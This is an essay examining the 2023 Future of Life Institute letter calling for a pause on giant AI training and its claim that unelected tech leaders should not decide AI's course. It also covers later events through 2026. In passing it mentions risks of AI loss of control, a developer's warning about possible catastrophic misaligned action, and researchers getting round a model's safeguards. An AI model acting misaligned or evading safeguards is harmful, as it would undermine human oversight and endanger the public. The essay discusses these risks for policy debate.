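# The 2023 AI Pause Letter and Its Claim That Unelected Tech Leaders Should Not Decide

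## How the letter was written and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, is an open letter of about 600 words to the companies that build artificial intelligence. It calls on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A sentence in the second paragraph raises the larger question of who has the right to make such choices: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." People still argue about that claim, and the argument depends a good deal on the surrounding text, who wrote the letter and who signed it.

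OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, on 14 March, as Guzman reported in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (2023). GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text and can then answer questions, write code or draft a contract. In OpenAI's tests, it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while the previous model scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI conceded that its output still contained invented facts and reasoning errors.

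Competitors were hurrying too. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had launched a chatbot version of the Bing search engine with the words "a race starts today", and a manager at Google had proclaimed a "Code Red". FLI was using the companies' own word when it wrote of a race. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT course paper that draws on interviews with early signatories, reports both companies' statements.

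The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several others started it in 2014. Its staff work on what they call "extreme large-scale risks", which according to TIME include nuclear war and superintelligent AI. They already had considerable experience with open letters. FLI's *FLI Open Letters* lists 34,378 signatures for a letter against autonomous weapons and 11,251 for an earlier one on research priorities for AI.

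### The text, in order

In the letter's first sentence, FLI wrote that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, and it cited twelve works in a footnote as support. Some of the researchers cited were unhappy about it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted four of them, three of whom had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper critical of ever larger language models. One of the three, the linguist Emily Bender, wrote on Twitter that the harms in her paper had "never been about 'too powerful AI'". She said they were about people concentrating power, and about damage to the information ecosystem and the natural ecosystem. Tegmark replied that a citation meant only that the cited work supported that one sentence. This doesn't really answer Bender, because the sentence is about AI with human-competitive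 intelligence, which she said was not her paper's subject.

The rest of the opening paragraph cites the Asilomar AI Principles, a list that FLI coordinated at a 2017 conference. According to the principles, advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth, and people should plan for it with matching care. FLI wrote that nobody was planning with that care, and that the labs were instead in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control.

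The letter then lists four questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilization? The claim that unelected tech leaders should not make "such decisions" comes directly after these questions, so the phrase refers to all four. The letter then sets a condition, which FLI printed in bold, that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we" are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The letter also requires stronger confidence for systems with larger potential effects.

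To support its case, FLI ended the paragraph with OpenAI's own recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. "We agree," FLI wrote. "That point is now."

The letter calls for the pause only after this. FLI wanted the labs to agree voluntarily to a public, verifiable pause that included every key actor. If they could not do this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The pause would cover only the training of bigger models, so companies could go on selling and improving the models they had.

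The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", as Kahn (2023) pointed out on the first day in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, which it said most researchers treat as a good proxy for power. This could work in principle, but OpenAI had refused to publish how much computation GPT-4 took, citing competition and safety, so outsiders in March 2023 could not have said what that threshold would be.

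Labs and independent experts were to use the six months to write a shared set of safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were to be strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as legal precedent. The OECD wording is that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which seems a noticeably lower standard. FLI also asked developers to refocus their research on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, among other qualities.

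A longer list is for policymakers, with AI developers helping them:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
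- well-funded institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

FLI admitted in its FAQ that building all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter ends with the hope of a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has. Its last footnote lists examples as evidence that societies can stop developing a technology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous).

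### Drafting, embargo and false names

FLI's staff wrote the letter. According to the FAQ, they did so "in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. Tegmark told Reuters that Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had no role in drafting it. According to Struckman and Kupiec, FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication. Those people could only sign the text as written or decline, and several signed with reservations. The wording of the claim is therefore FLI's, and a signature is weak evidence that the signer would have put it that way.

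At least one claim seems to have been dropped before publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at an MIT event in April that an earlier version included the claim that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. He said this was untrue and called the letter "sort of silly" for that reason. The published text does not mention GPT-5.

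FLI had put the letter under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early, and pranksters added names before FLI was ready to publish. The names of Altman and Bill Gates both appeared near the top of the list, which made Altman seem to be petitioning against his own company. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's officers, told the journalist Brandon Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name appeared again after the embargo lifted, as did the rapper Ja Rule's, Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Other impostors signed as Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

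FLI responded by holding back new names from the public list until its staff had checked them, though it kept collecting signatures. It said in a notice under the letter that it had directly verified the signatures "near the top", and its FAQ also limits this assurance to the top of the list. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, warned TIME's readers that the magazine could not confirm every name. His article appeared on 29 March, a week after the date on the letter, which is why some accounts put the letter one week after GPT-4 and others two.

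The signatories at the top of the list, at least, were genuine, and FLI presented them to the press that same Wednesday. The letter's claim about unelected tech leaders was evidently deliberate, since Bengio and Tegmark both made similar points there. Bengio spoke of a conflict between democratic values and the way companies were developing these tools. Tegmark said the present risk was that "we lose control to a bunch of unelected people in tech companies".

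### The names on the list

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the research institute Mila, had won the Turing Award for pioneering work on deep learning, the technique behind GPT-4. Russell taught computer science at Berkeley and had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Musk was running Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter in 2023. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, and his foundation was a major donor to FLI. Steve Wozniak had co-founded Apple. Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had written the bestseller *Sapiens*.

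Some less famous signatures arguably matter more to the letter's claim about who should hold power. Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard who writes on democracy, directed the university's Safra Center for Ethics. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, had spent much of his career studying how political institutions, and the people who control them, make countries rich or poor. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, ran an institute on technology and society at the University of Toronto. None of the three appears in FLI's account of the drafting.

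Some signatories worked in the AI industry. One was Emad Mostaque, himself an unelected tech leader as chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He said soon afterwards that he did not agree with everything in the letter and did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also signed. Perrigo found no OpenAI employees on the list at launch.

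The number of people who signed is uncertain. Kahn counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and Reuters counted more than 1,800 two days later. Yet that same day, Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the figure at over 30,000. The most likely explanation is the freeze, with the reporters counting the names on display and FLI counting everything in the queue. A PDF that FLI made on 5 May 2023 gives 27,565, which would fit FLI having removed some names from the queue. Struckman and Kupiec, writing at about that time, give more than 50,000, far above any figure from FLI. The counter on FLI's page stood at 31,810 in August 2026, the same as in May, so signing has in effect stopped.

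### No lab paused

None of the companies agreed to the request. A spokesperson for Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI researchers, told Kahn it was helpful that people were starting to debate different approaches to safety. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the situation "sort of a collective action problem" and guessed that the organisers had wanted to start a conversation, as Fortune (2023) reported. Altman did say in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", but he was describing the company's schedule. He made no promise to keep to it, and no one had a way to verify it. In the same remarks, he said that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues.

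"I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," Tegmark told Albergotti (2023) that September in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Musk also said he had not thought anyone would agree to a pause.

On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused" and that if anything they had sped up, with vast new investments in computing infrastructure. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Governments did not impose the moratorium that the letter had proposed as a fallback. Aguirre could point to an American executive order on sharing safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act, but the labs remained free to train larger models.

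## What the claim says, premise by premise

With no pause and no moratorium, the choices at issue stayed with the people who run the labs. Whether that is wrong depends on an argument that nobody wrote out in the letter. The Future of Life Institute asked its four questions, about propaganda, the automation of "all the jobs", nonhuman minds that might "outsmart" people, and losing control, and then went straight to the claim without giving reasons. The missing steps are probably something like this:

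1. These choices affect everyone, and some of them may be impossible to undo.
2. By training and releasing ever stronger systems, company leaders in effect make these choices.
3. Nobody should make choices of this kind without authorisation from the people affected, or accountability to them.
4. Company leaders have neither.
5. So company leaders must not make these choices.

Authorisation means that the people entitled to hand over a power have done so, for example through an election or a law. Accountability means having to answer for a decision to people who can correct it or remove whoever made it. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Hardly anyone denies that losing control of civilization would affect everybody. People disagree about whether company leaders are choosing to risk that loss, and about whether they would need authorisation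 if they were.

### Who may decide, and whether it is safe

The letter's next sentence makes building powerful AI conditional on confidence in its effects. That is a separate argument from the claim about unelected tech leaders, and either can be right while the other is wrong.

Suppose engineers could prove that a system would never escape human control or hurt anyone, and that it would do every paid job better and more cheaply than a person. The system would pass the safety test, but the head of a single company, by selling it, would still decide for everybody whether people go on working. Now suppose that a fairly elected parliament, after a long debate, votes to build a system that most researchers think could kill millions. Its members would be acting recklessly even though they had their voters' authorisation.

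In October 2025, FLI published a statement that treated safety and public support as separate conditions. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually all cognitive tasks, until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Either condition could be met without the other. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, covered the statement in its newsletter.

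The two arguments overlap at one point, because somebody has to judge when confidence is high enough. If the company selling the product makes that judgment, even a reader concerned only with safety has a reason to care who decides.

### Are company leaders really making these choices?

In 2023 the letter's sharpest critics criticized its questions. Bender welcomed the one about propaganda and called the rest hype. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, addressed the questions in turn in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that in each case FLI had picked a speculative version of the problem and ignored the one already hurting people.

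They wrote that propaganda is easy to make and hard to distribute, so machines that write more of it change little. They worried more about people trusting chatbots that produce plausible mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they doubted that a model's score on an exam for humans is good evidence of its usefulness at work, and they accused FLI of "criti-hype", which is criticism that makes a product sound more powerful than it is. On nonhuman minds and loss of control, they accepted that long-term risks deserve some thought, but said these "sci-fi worries" had drawn resources away from ordinary security flaws, such as chatbots that leak confidential data.

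If they were right, the claim has a problem. Nobody can wrongly take a decision that isn't there to take.

Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote supports FLI's case, though. They expected AI tools to shift power from workers to a few companies, which is a complaint about who holds power. Another part of their critique is more damaging to that case. They thought the knowledge needed to build language models was already widespread, that the cost was falling fast, and that new risks would come mainly from the thousands of apps built on the models. A compressed model of roughly GPT-3's class could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. If they were right, too many people make decisions about AI for a small group of leaders to control them.

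The evidence since then has gone against them on jobs. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, partly to get away from exam-style tests. It uses real computer-based projects from fields such as architecture, product design and video game development, and an AI agent succeeds only when its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the table in the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

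That is still fewer than half the projects, and a test made of freelance computer work leaves out nurses and plumbers, so "all the jobs" remains an exaggeration. But FLI's question about work is no longer silly. The table is also relevant to who decides. The other models scored on the index, including Anthropic's own previous one, got between 17.9% and 21.3%, so one company's release roughly doubled the share of projects that the best available model could complete. Capability looks much more concentrated here than in the world of interchangeable apps that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

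Loss of control is harder to measure. In its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had trained, meaning the one that most reliably acted as its developers intended. It added that without further progress, its methods "could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned action" in significantly more advanced systems. This could be called criti-hype from the seller, though doubting its own safety methods is an odd way for a company to promote its product. Anthropic was still working on more advanced systems when it published the warning.

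### The race objection

Six months after the letter, Tegmark himself told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom" with their competitors, and that "no company can pause alone". If that is true, company leaders may not be deciding at all, which is a more awkward problem for the claim.

No single tech leader decides whether AI as a whole advances. A trawler captain who stays in port does not save the cod, since the other boats catch them. Pichai had made much the same point when he spoke of a collective action problem. Tegmark's evidence is second-hand, and an executive talking to a campaigner has a reason to say he has no choice. If it is all true, it would partly excuse individual leaders, but it would make the situation worse for everybody else, because nobody, elected or not, would be choosing the pace of development.

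FLI's letter describes both an "out-of-control race" and a group of leaders who make the decisions, and strictly speaking, these ideas conflict. A more modest version of the premise still holds. Company leaders set the pace together, and none of them can stop the race alone, but each decides what to release, when, to whom and with which safeguards.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A case from 2026 gives some idea of how much a single company can decide alone. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Such a tool is as useful to attackers as to defenders, and on 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available.

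No law required this. Anthropic noted in a footnote to the system card that its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require it either. Anthropic also chose who would get the model. *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that over 40 more organisations that maintain important software also got access. The aim was to let defenders patch their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

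Many people liked the decision. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, called it "a reasonable trade-off". Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised a "public-spirited process". They may well have been right, but they were praising how Anthropic used its power, and FLI's claim is about whether a company should have such power. Every organisation outside the chosen group had to wait for protection and had no say in the matter. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 more companies, the White House objected on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

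Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic did release a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Separate AI systems screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic had brought in outside testers, including the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute, but the company itself decided that confidence was high enough, judging the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

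Anthropic held a model back alone for about two months and survived, so the race objection that "no company can pause alone" is too strong as a statement about releases. It might still be true of training, which is what FLI wanted to pause. Anthropic went on using the model internally, developed its successor and launched that as soon as it thought it could. A company with a clear lead can also wait more easily than one that is behind.

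Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the two new models, Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

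Company leaders had decided on the release, then, and their decision stood for three days.

### What "delegated" can mean

To delegate a power is to have it and hand it to someone else, as parliaments do when they let a minister write detailed regulations. Nobody ever delegated power over AI. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set up companies, raised money and trained models, and no law stopped them. If "delegate" is taken literally, FLI was forbidding something that had not happened.

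The sensible reading is "must not be left to". A government that could regulate a decision and doesn't has left it to whoever acts first. In 2023 one could object that governments had no practical way to stop a model release and so had no decision to leave to anyone. That objection is much weaker now. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The order worked within hours, so the company leaders had been deciding with the state's tacit permission.

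The order also complicates the premise that company leaders have neither authorisation nor accountability. They always had a little of both. Company law lets them run a business, their boards can fire them, and courts can make them pay damages. But a board answers mainly to investors, and a customer can only leave, so none of this makes them accountable to the people affected. Since June 2026 there has also been some government oversight. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments on security and reporting (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

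An official who can reverse a decision provides some accountability, but it is patchy because the general framework for showing new models to the government before release is voluntary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order had not followed a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. It also agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, and so more or less accepted that its leaders should not have the last word.

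### A say for everyone affected

Political philosophers usually appeal to the all-affected principle to explain why choices of this kind need permission. Warren (2017) states the intuition behind it in *The All Affected Interests Principle*: "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life." Most theories of democracy start from a fixed group of citizens in a fixed territory. Fung and Gray explain that the principle instead gives people a say because a decision affects their interests, regardless of their citizenship.

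The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, which gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, would give nearly everyone on earth a vote on nearly everything. A group can't vote on who belongs to it before it exists, so somebody has to settle that first. The principle settles it by including everyone affected, but who is affected depends on which option wins, and nobody knows that before the vote. The group therefore has to include everyone whom any possible option might affect.

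Many readers take that as proof that the principle is flawed, and for a town's parking rules it surely is. The result is much less absurd for FLI's questions about replacement and loss of control, because those would affect everyone on earth. Jobs are a messier case. If people deserve a say because they have something at stake, then a translator whose trade is disappearing might deserve more of one than a retired plumber, and equal votes start to look wrong.

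The principle also requires more than the word "unelected" suggests. The June order affected foreigners who cannot vote in American elections, and some European lawmakers complained of a "kill switch".

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises five objections to the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds because it "does not answer to a demand of legitimization". He also argues that wider participation duplicates existing institutions, that it uses up resources in ways that themselves lead to injustice, that the public has its own moral blind spots, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that make people call for it.

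Of his objections, only the one about legitimacy applies to FLI's claim. People normally question a decision-maker's legitimacy when the decision-maker can give them orders, as a state can. A company that sells a chatbot doesn't order anyone to use it. This argument is reasonable for chatbots but weak for a loss of control, which people couldn't avoid by choosing not to use the product.

The rest of Himmelreich's case mostly doesn't affect the claim, since FLI never asked for a public vote on training runs. He proposes improving the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that make collective decisions, and the new regulators on FLI's list would fit that quite well. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) defends the broader idea against eight sceptical arguments that it treats as misconceptions, while accepting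 that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

### Judges, biologists and ordinary firms

The claim fails as a general rule against unelected people making big decisions. American federal judges and the people who set interest rates at most central banks are unelected, and their decisions change millions of lives. But they are authorised to make those decisions. Legislators created their posts, set the limits of their powers and can change those limits, and judges have to publish reasons for decisions that a higher court can overturn. FLI needs to object that tech leaders lack this authorisation, which the word "unelected" describes only loosely.

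The precedent cited by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is more troublesome. In its FAQ, FLI pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Scientists had halted some of these experiments because of possible hazards. At the conference, leading scientists and government experts prohibited certain experiments and set rules for doing others safely. FLI credits this with "huge progress in biotechnology". But nobody had elected the scientists either, so if unelected experts must not decide, it is unclear why Asilomar is a model.

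The same puzzle applies to the letter itself, because FLI first asked the labs to agree on a pause among themselves, which would have been a decision by unelected tech leaders.

The best answer is that holding back, as when a scientist postpones an experiment, leaves the choice open for others to make later, while releasing a dangerous organism closes it. On this view, people need permission to expose everyone else to a serious risk, but not to restrain themselves. Anthropic would then have needed less authority in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview, than in June, when it released Fable 5. The distinction isn't absolute, because delay harms anyone the technology would have cured, and in April Anthropic was also choosing whose software to protect first.

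Ordinary firms are the hardest case for the claim. Carmakers reshaped cities and social networks changed how people get their news, all without a vote beforehand. If every business decision with large effects on others needed authorisation, hardly any business could operate. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argued that even in an ideal world there should be limits on what people get to vote on. FLI therefore needs a reason why AI is different, and the only good one is in the first premise, that these choices affect everyone and some of them may be impossible to undo.

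That reason doesn't fit the four questions equally well. The Remote Labor Index makes it fairly plain that the companies' releases matter for jobs. But societies have let firms replace workers with machines for two centuries, and have dealt with the results afterwards through taxes, labour laws and pensions. A loss of control might leave no chance to deal with the results afterwards, so the case for asking permission first is far stronger. But it is much less certain that releasing today's models amounts to deciding that question.

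## Whether the signatories were in a position to say it

Many people who read the claim in 2023 judged it by who was making it and never considered its premises. The most famous signatory, Elon Musk, ran three companies and had never been elected to office. FLI is a non-profit whose directors don't answer to voters either. These readers objected that the signatories and FLI lacked standing, meaning the moral position to make a criticism, which is separate from whether the criticism is true.

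### Musk and Mostaque

Musk had helped create OpenAI, the company the pause would have hit hardest, and had left it on poor terms, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. He was also starting a rival, xAI, which a Nevada filing shows he incorporated on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. The press found the filing in April, Musk announced the company in July, and its chatbot, Grok, followed in November. xAI ranked the model behind Grok below GPT-4, so the pause would have let Musk train it while OpenAI had to wait.

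Emad Mostaque of Stability AI was in a similar position. Three weeks after the letter appeared, his company released its StableLM language models, which were far too small for the proposed pause to cover.

In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis argued that the letter's threshold suggested a motive other than reducing risk. FLI set the limit at the level of OpenAI's best product, which he said gave everyone else time to catch up, including companies that employed some of the signatories. In his view, drafters who wanted to reduce the risks could have set a much lower limit and asked for a pause longer than six months, since no democracy could pass the laws they wanted in that time.

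He is right about the six months, as FLI more or less admitted. The argument about the threshold is weaker than it looks, because a lower limit would have protected OpenAI's lead by stopping other companies from building what it was already selling. Any limit on AI development helps some company, depending on how far along each one is when the limit takes effect.

It is also unclear whether Musk's motive was commercial. DP Tribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that he gave FLI $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, long before he had a competing chatbot. Tegmark told Reuters that the theory that Musk was trying to slow down the competition was "quite hilarious". Musk may have been sincerely worried and also glad of the delay.

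### Who paid for FLI

Some people also suspected that FLI spoke for Musk because he funded it. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major" donor. PC Gamer reported that the foundation gave about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the largest donor FLI listed. Musk was also an adviser to FLI, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022).

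The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that FLI received $670.5 million in contributions in 2021, so Musk's gift was about 0.6% of the total. Most of the rest came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. FLI's *Finances* page describes him as "our largest donor by far" and says he has no role in its decisions.

But 2021 was a highly unusual year. FLI's contributions from 2014 to 2020 totalled only $13.5 million and never exceeded $3.3 million in one year. Musk's $10 million must therefore have arrived in instalments or by some route outside FLI's accounts. If all of it passed through those accounts, he supplied roughly three-quarters of what FLI received in its first seven years. So Musk's money was very important to FLI when it was small, but mattered much less after Buterin's gift, two years before the letter.

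When FLI published the letter, one of its board members, Jaan Tallinn, had invested in two of the labs the letter addressed. Fortune (2020) reported that he was an early backer of OpenAI, and in 2021 he led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic. Tallinn co-founded FLI, has donated to it and still sits on its board. FLI says he is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. It now refuses donations from all AI companies, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI.

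### Does hypocrisy make the claim false?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), described two ways to silence a critic without disputing what he says: reply that he does the same thing himself, or that he helped bring about what he condemns. Both replies could be made against Musk, who was starting an AI company and had co-founded OpenAI. Neither shows that he was wrong, because the premises behind the letter's claim are equally strong or weak no matter who states them.

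Some of the letter's critics had conflicts of interest too. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, worked for Hugging Face, an AI company with its own stake in how governments regulate the industry. A conflict of interest does not settle whether she or the signatories were right.

People may also ask for limits on their own power. A rich man who votes to raise his own taxes but doesn't send the treasury a cheque in the meantime isn't contradicting himself, because he may reasonably be willing to pay only if others do. A company leader can likewise be willing to pause only if competitors do. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious".

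This reply works better for the claim than for the pause. The pause would have required almost no sacrifice from Musk and Mostaque, so their support for it is poor evidence of sincerity. The claim, however, applies to models of any size, so it rules out Musk making these decisions at xAI, and anyone who quotes it against him has accepted it.

One of the complaints about Musk even supports the claim, because it is about an unelected tech leader making decisions about an information channel that millions of people used. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter cites, told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for him to sign a warning about propaganda after a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter under his ownership. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for its data, and she said this had already affected her lab's work on misinformation.

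The Future of Life Institute asked for a decision it had no power to make. Unelected people petition governments and companies all the time, and democracy would be worse if they stopped.

The objection does damage trust in FLI, however, which matters where readers had to rely on its judgment. Readers can check for themselves whether the claim follows from its premises, but few could check whether GPT-4 was the right threshold for a pause. On that question, it is reasonable to care who benefits from the answer.

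The claim that unelected tech leaders should not decide also damages FLI's own position, because FLI picked the letter's four questions and consulted a few experts of its own choosing. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities and its account of AI served FLI's supporters. The letter proposed that the labs write safety rules with "independent outside experts", but didn't name them or explain who would appoint them. Deciding what people debate is a kind of power, though not a government's, and nobody had authorised FLI to hold it.

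### What the signatories meant

Most signatories were not billionaires, and few had a company to protect. To find out what the signatories thought, Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT, sending 143 emails in all. They got 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including professors, software developers and chief executives.

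Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its FAQ that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent".

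Vardi signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement by many tech leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. None of the people who contributed thought AI could be left wholly to the market, but they differed considerably on the alternative. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research firm, wanted outsiders to be able to examine the data and training methods, but he did not want OpenAI to stop its work. Vardi and two others mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

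Several signatories came closer to the claim. Reiner feared that a very few companies were about to become more powerful than the largest nation states. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, objected that huge companies were making fortunes from publicly funded science. Perilli didn't want anyone, including himself, to decide how a model should respond to people around the world. An anonymous signatory nearly restated FLI's sentence as a question, asking whether society should "continue to outsource decisions" about deployment to a few tech executives.

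Not everyone had much faith in governments to decide instead. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, said that governments generally didn't understand technology "except as a generator of tax revenues". Phillip Isola, an MIT professor and former visiting scientist at OpenAI, would have been more comfortable if AI development happened only in research. That would take the decisions away from company leaders and give many of those decisions to professors, who are also unelected.

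This evidence is thin. The study was a course paper without peer review, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge "unabashed sampling bias" and a very small sample. They heard only from people who had signed, and about three-quarters of their emails produced nothing. The MIT addresses skewed the sample further. But the interviewees read and approved how the paper represents them, so the individual quotations are probably fair.

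The bigger gap for judging the claim is that none of the twenty questions on the written form asked who should make decisions about AI. They covered matters such as whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen. The remarks about power came up in interviews and open answers, so the study does not show what share of the signatories agreed that company leaders had no right to decide. Refusing to trust the free market completely is also a much weaker position than FLI's. For example, governments regulate airlines closely but still let airline executives decide where to fly.

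### Bengio, Russell, Harari and Allen

Four of the better-known signatories put their own views on record in 2023, and they didn't all stress the same thing.

Yoshua Bengio supported both the pause and the claim. At FLI's press event, he explicitly endorsed the six-month pause and spoke about the conflict with democratic values. That autumn, in an essay on catastrophic risk for the *Journal of Democracy*, he worried that AI could concentrate power and that people could lose control of it.

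Yuval Noah Harari argued in *The Economist* in April that democracy is a conversation, and that machines able to master language could destroy it. He wanted a public agency to check new AI tools before release, as regulators check new medicines. This goes beyond a pause because a company would need authorisation for each release, which is close to what the claim requires.

Stuart Russell's case was mostly about how little is known about these systems. In a *Guardian* article that April, which Struckman and Kupiec cite, he described asking Sébastien Bubeck, lead author on a paper about GPT-4's abilities, whether the model had developed internal goals of its own. "We have no idea," Bubeck replied. That is a strong reason to pause and investigate, and it supports the letter's condition that developers be confident before they build, but it would be an equally strong reason if an elected minister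 ran the lab.

Danielle Allen, a theorist of democracy, argued in the *Washington Post* that April that democracy was not ready for the next level of AI, rather than defending the claim directly. Her argument supports the pause, because institutions need time to prepare. But it makes the claim harder to defend, since a democracy that isn't ready for AI may not be ready to take over the decisions either.

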